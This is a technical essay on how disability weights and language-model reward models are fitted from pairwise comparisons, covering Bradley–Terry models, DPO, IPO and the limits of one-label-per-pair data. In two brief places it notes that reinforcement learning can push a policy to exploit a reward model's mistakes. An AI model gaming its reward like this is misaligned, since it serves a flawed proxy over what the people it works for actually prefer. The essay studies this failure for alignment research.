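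This is a reasonable defence of measuring health, but it does not show that health is the right quantity for setting priorities. A planner who wants to improve people's lives and relies on these weights could badly undervalue treatment for infertility, and collecting more answers to the same question would not correct the error.

### How much the countries agreed

The severities estimated from each survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence of common values across cultures. Nord thought they had overstated the agreement.

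A correlation ignores the zero and unit of each scale. *Disability Weights* gives an example in which Indonesians could think the worst disabilities are 10 percent as bad as death and Peruvians 90 percent, yet their answers about who is healthier could still match perfectly. Salomon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether countries agree about such trade-offs, because the household surveys had not included the programme questions. They also noted that short descriptions could exaggerate agreement by leaving out details that people in different places would judge differently.

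### New descriptions and an old anchor

*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, doubling the sample, and estimated weights for 235 health states. The old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992 for states whose descriptions had not changed. Whether respondents imagined a condition lasting a week or a lifetime also made little difference.

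Changing a description could affect the weight much more. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when the researchers added difficulty communicating and relating to other people to its description. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The hearing example also makes it harder to separate health from welfare, because social isolation depends partly on how other people behave.

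The programme questions worked poorly in the new survey. If people weigh the numbers, many more should choose the programme against the non-fatal illness when it prevents 10,000 cases than when it prevents 1,500. Haagsma and colleagues found that the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among people with less education and 19 points among those with the most. The answers also varied little with the severity of the illness. Both patterns would be expected if many people answered at random. The 2010 web respondents had done better, perhaps because they were highly educated volunteers interested in the subject.

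Salomon and colleagues therefore reused the 2010 programme answers to anchor the 2013 weights. Haagsma and colleagues, who also calculated separate European weights, fitted a flexible curve from their severities to the published 2010 weights. As they point out, their results add no new information about how people weigh disability against death. They considered two other anchors, the standard gamble and questions about trading length of life for health, but thought both had limitations in a web survey of the public.

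Doubling the number of respondents did little to narrow the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for severe multiple sclerosis was 0.522 to 0.857 in the 2010 round and 0.534 to 0.858 in the 2013 round. The European study reported a much narrower interval, 0.594 to 0.757, from about half as many people. Its method appears to anchor to the 2010 weights as if they were exact, which would leave out their uncertainty.

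### Later rounds and national studies

The 2015 round used weights for 235 health states from the pooled surveys, as *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* describes. The weights selected in VIMC's *General Guidance for DALYs calculation* (2019), a guide for researchers who model the effects of vaccines, did not change between the 2016 and 2017 rounds.

National studies have found larger differences. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.669, about three times the 2013 figure. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, surveyed 37,318 people and found that 55 of 226 comparable weights differed from the 2013 ones by more than a factor of two. These differences may come from people's judgments, from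 translation or from how each study anchored its scale, and we cannot separate these causes using the final weights alone. Comparing the fitted severities would at least remove the effect of the anchor. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 people. They again used paired comparisons and a probit regression, with a flexible curve to place the results between 0 and 1.

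## Reward models trained on one answer per pair

The disability surveys collected thousands of answers about each health state, but AI developers who train language models on human judgements usually have one answer about each response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked two chatbots who the president of South Africa was. The first answered "Jacob Zuma". The second named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second response. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and which one the person preferred.

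A developer turns such records into numbers by training a reward model. The developer replaces the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. Training minimises the same logistic loss as in the list experiment, so it fits the Bradley–Terry model with r as the utility.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model, called the policy, to give high-reward responses more often. A policy that changes too much can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the language model before this training.

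### Every prompt has its own zero

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′) between two responses y and y′ to a prompt x. The loss therefore stays the same if we add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from the reward of every response to another. Papers that derive new training methods, such as *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), rely on these per-prompt constants cancelling. A trained network still gives each prompt a particular zero point, but that zero point comes from the starting weights and how the network generalises.

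Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because all n responses share the prompt, and so is a comparison of two policies' average rewards on the same prompts. But a developer who keeps only the responses that score above a fixed threshold, such as 2, as examples for further training might discard good answers to one prompt and keep bad answers to another. More comparisons of the usual kind would not fix this.

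Comparing responses to different prompts would link the zero points of the prompts' reward scales. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*) see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, so annotators should choose the better one more often. However, easy comparisons give less information about the size of the gap, and Sun, Shen and Ton advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward when the aim is to estimate gaps. It is also unclear what an annotator should look for when comparing a good poem with a correct sum.

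The unit could also differ between prompts. Suppose annotators pick the better of two answers to an arithmetic question 99 percent of the time, and the better of two poems 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward gaps are then 4.6 and 0.4. The arithmetic gap is about eleven times as large, but that may just be because a wrong sum is easier to spot than a weak poem.

### Gaps that nobody observed

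Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A reward model's training data typically has N responses and N/2 comparisons, with each response compared once. If each response had its own independent score, fitting the data would push every winner's score up and every loser's score down without limit, and no chain of comparisons would connect one pair to another. Information about the size of gaps therefore has to come from treating similar pairs alike.

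For example, suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response that cites a source and one that doesn't. Annotators label each pair once and choose the response with the source 700 times. A network that can detect only whether a response cites a source will settle on a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Now suppose those 700 pairs were answers to factual questions and the other 300 were poems. A network that can tell the two kinds apart can fit every label, so the gap keeps growing in one direction for factual answers and in the other for poems. The fitted gap therefore depends on the choice of network as well as on the labels.

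Sun and colleagues prove that the gaps fitted by a multilayer perceptron approach the true ones under certain assumptions. Quality must vary smoothly with the network's internal representation of the text, annotators' errors must follow the logistic curve, and training must come close to the best possible fit. The guarantee is very weak in high dimensions. Apart from logarithmic terms, the bound on the error shrinks like

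n^(−s/(s + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the representation and s measures how regular the true preferences are. Liu and colleagues give d as 4,096 for a version of the language model LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. If s is 4, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many comparisons. Reward models work with far fewer, so they must benefit from some structure that the theorem leaves out.

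The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the misfit by the surplus in the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which the Hodge decomposition would remove. A larger network can reduce other errors but not this misfit. Checking a triangle requires the win probabilities of all three pairs, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain.

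### Counting comparisons when the features are known

We can more easily analyse how many comparisons are needed if we treat the network's representation as a fixed list of features. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and training finds the weights by logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it cancels and we can't estimate its weight from the answers.

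A weighted sum of 4,096 features can reproduce any labels on 4,096 pairs, even random ones, if the feature differences are linearly independent. The data are then separable, and the rewards grow for as long as training continues, as they did for the sorted list.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between predicting someone's answers and recovering the weights in their utility function. They assume m features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the answers contain no errors and the pairs come from a fixed source, the number of comparisons needed to predict new answers from that source with an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to m/ε.

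It can be impossible to recover the weights from the same data. Suppose every comparison is between two flats, and the second is always cheaper, larger and closer to work. Everyone prefers the second flat, so a model can predict the answers perfectly without learning how people trade rent against size. It could then be badly wrong when comparing a cheap small flat with an expensive large one. Ge and colleagues use pairs of this kind to prove that no algorithm can always recover the weights, however many comparisons it receives. A reward model that predicts held-out labels well may have the same weakness, and reinforcement learning can push a policy towards responses that expose it.

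If the errors have a known form, win rates show the sizes of the gaps even when the second flat is better in every way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error in the weights falls like √(m/n), provided the pairs vary enough in every direction. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features and the best possible option beats the worst 73 percent of the time. If the two options in each pair differ on every feature, in random directions, about 400,000 answers bring the distance between the estimated and true lists of weights down to about 0.01.

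An analyst who can choose the pairs does not need the answers to contain errors. Each comparison can test whether a weight is above or below the middle of its remaining range, as in the search for a matching gamble. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of questions then grows like m·log(√m/ε), where ε is now the permitted distance. For ten features and a distance of 0.01, this is about 70 questions. This method requires the analyst to produce options with almost any combination of features, which is easy for imaginary flats but hard for written responses.

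When answers contain errors, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and follow the majority. This takes more repetitions as the questions approach ties. With the error rates in the example above, their guarantee requires about 42 million repetitions of each question. Majority voting ignores the size of each majority, which the Bradley–Terry fit uses to get by with fewer comparisons. An analyst who trusts the link function would do better to use the win rates.

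### Which uses need the gaps

Whether a developer needs to know the gaps between rewards depends on how the rewards will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, by which missing information is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

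With unlimited data, rewards can be recovered to much the same extent as utilities. Comparisons with logistic noise and choices between lotteries reveal the gaps between rewards, while error-free comparisons generally reveal less. Error-free comparisons of behaviour over several steps sometimes reveal more than an order, because the total reward is a sum, as with the pairs of household appliances. The result for noisy comparisons assumes that people have compared each pair many times, and one label per pair is far less data than that.

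| Use of the rewards | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n responses to a prompt | The order of the responses to that prompt |
| Training a policy with a penalty for leaving the base model | Gaps, measured relative to the size of the penalty |
| Ranking policies by average reward on the same prompts | Gaps, in a unit that all prompts share |
| Keeping every response above a fixed score | Scores that are comparable across prompts |

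Best-of-n sampling picks the same response under any increasing transformation of the rewards. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley–Terry form. They propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without using the other response as input. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, and report that the classifier works well.

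The classifier's scores can give the right order but the wrong gaps. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and each is compared with the other two equally often. B's log-odds of winning are then 1.42 higher than A's. If C's reward rises to 10, the difference falls to 1.31, although the rewards of A and B haven't changed.

A ranking of outcomes is no longer enough when an AI agent's actions have uncertain results, because the agent is then choosing between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons are insufficient here, even if the agent only needs to find the best policy.

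### The same order, two different policies

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the chosen policy and this one, so it is highest when the two are the same. Adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt x multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities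 are normalized, so the optimal policy stays the same.

Changing a gap does matter. Suppose the base model gives three responses equal probability and β is 1.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.27 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 1.10 |

In the second row, the policy almost never gives the other two responses, and its divergence from the base is close to the maximum possible, ln 3. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 but the reward model assigns 0, 1 and 10, the policy scores 0.90 on the developer's objective, which is an average true reward of 2.00 minus a penalty of 1.10. The base model would score 1.00, and a policy trained on the true rewards would score 1.31.

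A developer can adjust β, but this only corrects the unit, because the policy depends on r/β. With rewards of 0, 1 and 10, a β of about 6.9 would reduce the probability of C to 66.5 percent and give A and B probabilities of 15.5 and 18.0 percent. The reward difference between B and C would still be nine times the difference between A and B, because dividing both by β doesn't change their ratio.

The annotators' noise sets the unit of the fitted reward. If the noise has scale s, fitting a Bradley–Terry model with unit noise yields r/s rather than r. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the coefficient developers usually call β is therefore the intended penalty divided by s. More careful annotators have a smaller s, so the fitted gaps are larger and the same β moves the policy further from the base.

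### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method known as DPO, uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Every policy is the best one for some reward function, namely

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + c(x)

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss makes c(x) cancel. Let h be the log of how much the policy has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the base model. The loss on a comparison is

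log(1 + e^(−βh))

so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, the two methods have the same best policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

With one label per pair, often no finite reward gap minimizes the loss. If annotators always prefer one response to another, widening the reward gap between them always lowers the loss, so the best policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. In DPO, β only converts between reward gaps and changes in probability, and the loss contains no separate penalty for moving away from the base model. A gap of 4.6 changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of 99 if β is 1, and by a factor of 1.6 if β is 10. But a gap of 46 changes the ratio by a factor of 99 even if β is 10.

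The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree about it. If people prefer one response 80 percent of the time, three labels will all favour it in 51 percent of samples, and a single label is always unanimous. When each response appears in only one comparison, half the responses in the dataset lose their only comparison. If the network can tell the responses apart, reducing the probabilities of all the losing ones towards zero lowers the loss.

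Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would have the same problem if developers trained the reward model to the minimum of its loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it works better in practice because developers regularise the reward model or stop its training early. This keeps the gaps between rewards finite, so the penalty in the next step can hold the policy near the base model. On this account, much of the scale comes from when and how the developer stopped training.

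The problem appeared in an experiment with three possible responses, A, B and C, and a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave A almost all the probability for every penalty tested.

### A fixed target for every pair

The same paper proposes identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with

(h − 1/(2β))²

Making h too large now increases the loss. If there are two responses and the base policy gives them equal probability, the trained policy gives the winner a probability of 51 percent when β is 10, 62 percent when β is 1 and 99.3 percent when β is 0.1. The penalty limits the policy again, even though the labels never conflict.

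But the finite gaps come from the formula. In the three-response experiment, the three targets can't all be met, because h for A over C must equal the sum of h for A over B and h for B over C. The best compromise sets h for each of those two steps to two thirds of its target, as the Hodge decomposition did when we counted every preference as 1. With β at 1, the policy gives C, B and A probabilities of 23, 32 and 45 percent, whatever the true gaps are.

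With unlimited data, IPO does respond to noise. It replaces a response's reward with the probability, at most 1, that it beats a response drawn at random from the source of the comparisons. In the earlier example, with C best, an even base and β at 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give C a probability of 40 percent, and rewards of 0, 1 and 10 raise it only to 45 percent. This limit protects the policy from a reward that is much too high, but it also prevents an exceptional response from counting for much more than a good one.

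*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops an online version of IPO, in which people or models judge responses that the policy writes during training. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), this method is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium. Apart from the effect of the penalty, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are cyclic, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

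*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. In an example from the appendix of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper, annotators compare two responses and never see a third, so any policy with the right ratio between the first two minimises the loss. With β at 1, probabilities of 41, 25 and 33 percent for the three responses fit as well as 6, 4 and 90 percent. In reinforcement learning the penalty would determine which of these policies is preferred, while under IPO it depends on the network and the training procedure.

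Wills and colleagues raise a related problem with DPO. They prove that as its loss falls towards the minimum, the policy more often shifts probability towards the preferred response in a pair. But suppose the base model gives a bad response nine times as often as a good one. Reducing this ratio to three would count as a success, even though the policy would still usually give the bad response.

The network may also be unable to represent any policy that matches the fitted rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then learns a compromise policy that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. This policy can reverse some preferences or even earn a lower average reward than the base model.

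Other researchers have tried to supply the missing information about how far apart two responses are. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving easy and hard pairs the same target, and uses a separate reward model to treat them differently. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a margin that reflects the strength of each preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines comparisons with the difference between two numerical ratings. One of its methods can learn when the ratings and comparisons cover different responses, without first estimating the missing ratings. A margin from a reward model still depends on how that model generalised from its own comparisons. Ratings add information about distance, but they bring back the calibration problems that led researchers to prefer comparisons.

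### Ranking policies without finding a reward

Even to find the best of several policies, a developer using a single reward function usually needs to know the sizes of the reward gaps between responses as well as their order, because each policy is a lottery over responses. But *The Feedback-Operator Theorem* (Saravanan, 2026) shows that feedback about the policies' overall consequences can sometimes rank the policies directly.

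Saravanan describes each policy by a list of consequences and each source of feedback by what it reveals about the differences between policies. By the theorem, feedback identifies the order of the policies exactly when any two differences that look the same in the feedback also have the same ranking. This condition applies only to differences that the available policies can produce.

Suppose one policy ranks above another if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and safety, and better on at least one. Feedback that reveals only the sum of the two changes can't distinguish a gain of 1 on each from a gain of 3 in helpfulness and a loss of 1 in safety. The first change is an improvement, but the second leaves the policies unranked. Measuring helpfulness and safety separately would identify the order. The sum would also be enough if, among the available policies, helpfulness and safety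 always rose or fell together.

When the ranking depends on several conditions like these and the measurement noise is normally distributed, the condition that is hardest to observe determines how much feedback the developer needs. If safety incidents are rare and hard to measure, more data on helpfulness won't settle the ranking.

Saravanan also proves that feedback can identify the order even when no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, could represent it. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) studies how Markov rewards relate to preferences and to utilities that depend on the whole history. The helpfulness example shows one way an order can lack a reward that represents it. Policy P scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, P′ scores 2 and 0, and Q scores 0 and 1. Q is unranked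 against both P and P′, so if each policy had a single number, all three numbers would have to be equal. But P′ ranks above P, so its number must be higher.

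## The same comparisons fitted by different networks

With one label per pair, the gaps between rewards depend largely on how the network treats similar responses. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, cite 0, 1, 2 and 10 sources, and annotators always prefer the response that cites more. A free table, with one adjustable number per response, gives equal steps, as it did for the sorted list. A reward that is linear in the number of sources has a single weight to adjust. Training increases that weight, but the steps keep the ratio 1 : 1 : 8 because the source counts are spaced that way.

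Some networks end in a bounded output layer, such as a sigmoid, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. No gap can then exceed 1, so the loss on each comparison can't get close to zero. B loses two of its three comparisons, and lowering its reward improves the fit on those two by more than it worsens the fit on the third. The loss approaches its minimum as A and B both go to 0 and C and D both go to 1. A wider output range pushes the rewards within each pair together less strongly.

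| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free table | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Linear in the number of sources | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Linear in log(1 + number of sources) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Free table with outputs limited to 0–3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Sigmoid output, in the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table shows the rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every model reproduces all six comparisons (the sigmoid does so at any finite stage of training), so we can't distinguish them by accuracy. But an agent that maximises expected reward would choose C over a coin toss between A and D under the free table, and the coin toss under the linear model. The models also give different rewards to new responses. For example, a response with six sources gets 0.6 from the linear model, 0.81 from the logarithmic one and nearly 1 from the sigmoid, while the free table has no entry for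 it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a bounded reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed list of ratings. Training on comparisons pushes preferred responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. The designers counter this by adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which tie parts of the scale to a stated level of quality. The labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one percentage point at each of four model sizes, but these benchmarks test only the order of responses, so they can barely detect a change in what the numbers mean.

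### When the fit reverses a unanimous preference

So far the choice of model has affected only the gaps between utilities, but when annotators disagree about some pairs, it can also reverse the order of a pair they all rank the same way. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when a linear reward is fitted with the logistic loss or almost any other convex loss, even if every annotator has compared every pair.

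In their construction, six responses differ in length and accuracy, both measured relative to response R. Two thirds of annotators score a response as its length plus three times its accuracy. The other third care only about brevity.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
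| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

R′ is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than R, so everyone prefers it. The fitted reward is about 0.42 × length + 0.09 × accuracy, which puts R′ below R.

Because a third of annotators disagree with the rest about P, Q and R, the loss on those comparisons has a finite minimum. For these three responses alone, the best fit puts P above Q and Q above R by 0.47 each. Length also falls in equal steps from P to Q to R, so a weight of 0.47 on length and none on accuracy reproduces those gaps exactly. Adding the near copies changes these weights only slightly. Annotators all agree on the order of R and R′, but the two differ so little that changing the weights enough to rank them correctly would raise the loss on the other comparisons by more than it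 would lower the loss on this one.

The published proof gives the majority a weight of 1 on each feature, which would make them prefer R. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that a different value repairs the proof, and the 3 used here works.

A free table fitted to complete comparisons never makes this mistake, because a response that everyone prefers to another also wins more comparisons overall, and the Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives it the higher number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain the difference by the fact that each comparison pushes the fit toward both the right order and a wide margin. A table can adjust one response without changing the others, but in a model with shared weights, widening the margin on one pair may put another pair in the wrong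 order.

Making the network more flexible does not guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d they need d(d + 1) + 2, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A given network may still respect every unanimous preference in the data its developer has.

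Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs with real rankings. In their dataset, groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time, described each statement by 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The fitted reward reversed 2.2 percent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of non-unanimous majority preferences. The second figure is harder to interpret because even a free table sometimes overrules a narrow majority. A different fitting method, which penalises each violated preference directly, produced linear rewards that reversed only 0.4 and 1.7 percent, respectively. A linear reward on the same features can therefore order the statements much better than the one fitted with the logistic loss.

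The choice of comparisons matters too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and spread evenly over all directions. In the example above, many of the comparisons were between responses that differed greatly in the length feature, and only one was between R and R′.

### Weight decay and early stopping

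When a reward has a single feature, weight decay (the penalty on large weights that limited the steps of the sorted list) changes only the unit. With several features, it also affects how much each one contributes. Suppose the four responses with 0, 1, 2 and 10 sources also have clarity grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that either feature alone gives the right order. A linear reward trained by gradient descent for a very long time, or with a very light penalty, approaches equal weights on the two features. The steps are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4.5, which puts C at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

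Stopping training early gives a different spacing. When training starts from zero, the first updates put more weight on the feature with the larger differences, so the weight on sources is about three times the weight on clarity, and C starts out at 0.24. A very heavy penalty has the same effect. Changing the unit of a feature also changes the spacing. If the clarity grades ran from 0 to 30 instead, with the same responses and preferences, long training would put C at 0.65, because a small weight on clarity would be enough to separate the responses.

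A penalty can even reverse a clear preference from a single annotator, as in this example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy, who cap the size of the weights, which has much the same effect as weight decay. Response K has one more unit of detail than L. Response M has 0.1 units less detail than L but 0.1 units more accuracy. The annotator values accuracy twice as much as detail, so prefers K to M and M to L. If we add λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the total loss on the three comparisons, the model gets the order right when λ is below about 0.015. Above that, it ranks L over M. Weight on detail helps fit both comparisons that involve K, so when the penalty keeps the weights small, the fitted model gives detail more weight than accuracy.

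Early stopping also sets the typical size of the gaps. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, stopped the first stage of training a reward model when the loss reached 0.3. If the gap were the same on every pair, that loss would correspond to a gap of 1.05 and a win probability of 74 percent. If the annotators were unanimous, training to a lower loss would have given a larger gap from the same labels.

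### Centring terms and margin terms

A centring term penalises the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. It is meant to keep rewards near zero, because the comparisons don't determine each prompt's zero point. If every response appears in only one pair and has its own free score, the term has no effect on the gap, because the two rewards can move apart by equal amounts in opposite directions. When responses appear in several pairs, the term does limit the gaps, so a developer who adds it only to fix the zero also fixes the unit. For three responses compared in all three pairs, adding 0.005 times the centring term to the total loss gives steps of about 3.4, exactly as the penalty with λ = 0.01 did for the sorted list.

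A margin term demands a larger gap for pairs with a stronger preference. The loss on a comparison becomes

log(1 + e^(m − gap))

where m might come from annotators who say that one response is "slightly" or "much" better. This adds information about distance, but long training dilutes it. Suppose annotators always rank C above B above A, with a margin of 1 between A and B and 3 between B and C. In a free table trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the steps are about 7.9 and 9.9 after 10,000 updates, and 12.5 and 14.5 after a million. The difference between the steps stays at 2, the difference between the margins, while both steps keep growing. Their ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.16 and eventually approaches 1, although the margins had a ratio of 3. Margins shape the scale only if something else, such as weight decay, early stopping or conflicting labels, keeps the gaps finite.

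### Different networks on new responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which depends only on the sign of each reward gap. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy and still give very different rewards. Researchers have long known that reward models trained on the same data can disagree. Banerjee and colleagues list 2023 work by Eisenstein and colleagues among earlier proposals to combine several models.

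Their own experiment isolates one small source of disagreement, the output layer. They trained a reward model based on Google's small language model Gemma-2B on about 50,000 comparisons, then added nine more output layers. They froze the rest of the network and trained all ten output layers for half a pass through the data. On four sets of test prompts, the variance among the ten rewards for the same response had a median above 3, a standard deviation of nearly 2. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially, so the layers differed in more than their zero points.

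Layers that differed only in their unit would also produce varying gaps, so that result does not show how much the ten layers differed in their relative gaps. All ten used the same frozen features, and the logistic loss is convex in the weights of a single linear layer, so much of the difference probably came from random starting weights whose effect a short training run had not removed. Ten fully separate networks could differ more.

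Banerjee and colleagues use the disagreement to restrain the policy. They penalize leaving the base model more where the rewards vary more, so the best policy depends on r/(βσ²) instead of r/β, where σ² is the variance among the layers. The scale of the reward then depends partly on how much the layers trained from ten random starts happened to differ.

Disagreement gives some warning of errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes five models that predict which of two responses people will prefer, each trained with its own random seed and its own share of the training prompts. Their combined prediction was right 92 percent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they agreed most, and 59 percent on the tenth where they agreed least. But disagreement was only moderately good at detecting errors in general, and it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

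Pretraining is one way reward models can come to share a bias. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They recorded the reward each model gave to every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

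The language models showed the same difference before any preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two words across 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes. Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" than Gemma did in every pairing, and the difference mostly grew with model size. They also trained new reward models with the same data and settings, and found the bias "surprisingly durable". The labels in such datasets mostly concern longer, ordinary responses, so the base model can still strongly influence the reward for a single word.

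*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a smaller effect in a setting closer to everyday use. Reward models tended to rank responses written by their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. The pattern remained when the comparison separated models by training data. If a policy and its reward model share a base model, part of the policy's reward may reflect that shared origin.

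### Does smoothness carry information about gaps?

A network tends to give similar rewards to responses with similar features. This is often reasonable, since a response with six sources probably deserves a reward between those for responses with two and ten.

Comparisons that involve trade-offs give the assumption some support. If a model overstated the value of accuracy relative to length, it would misorder some pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is longer. Good predictions on many such pairs are therefore evidence that the relative weights are right, but not that the overall spacing is. If r = length + 3 × accuracy predicts every answer, so does e^r, which makes the gaps between the best responses much larger. Choosing r over e^r means assuming that contributions from different features add up, as with the pairs of household appliances.

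Win rates can test that assumption. Suppose annotators prefer one source to none 60 percent of the time. With logistic noise, the model that is linear in the number of sources predicts that they prefer ten sources to two 96 percent of the time. The logarithmic model predicts 68 percent, and the equal-steps model predicts 60. A few dozen answers comparing ten sources with two would distinguish the linear model from the other two, and a few hundred would distinguish those two from each other. If each pair has only one label, a developer can instead group held-out pairs with similar predicted gaps and check how often annotators chose the higher-scoring response. This test still assumes that the noise is the same for all pairs, and averaging over a group can hide errors that cancel out.

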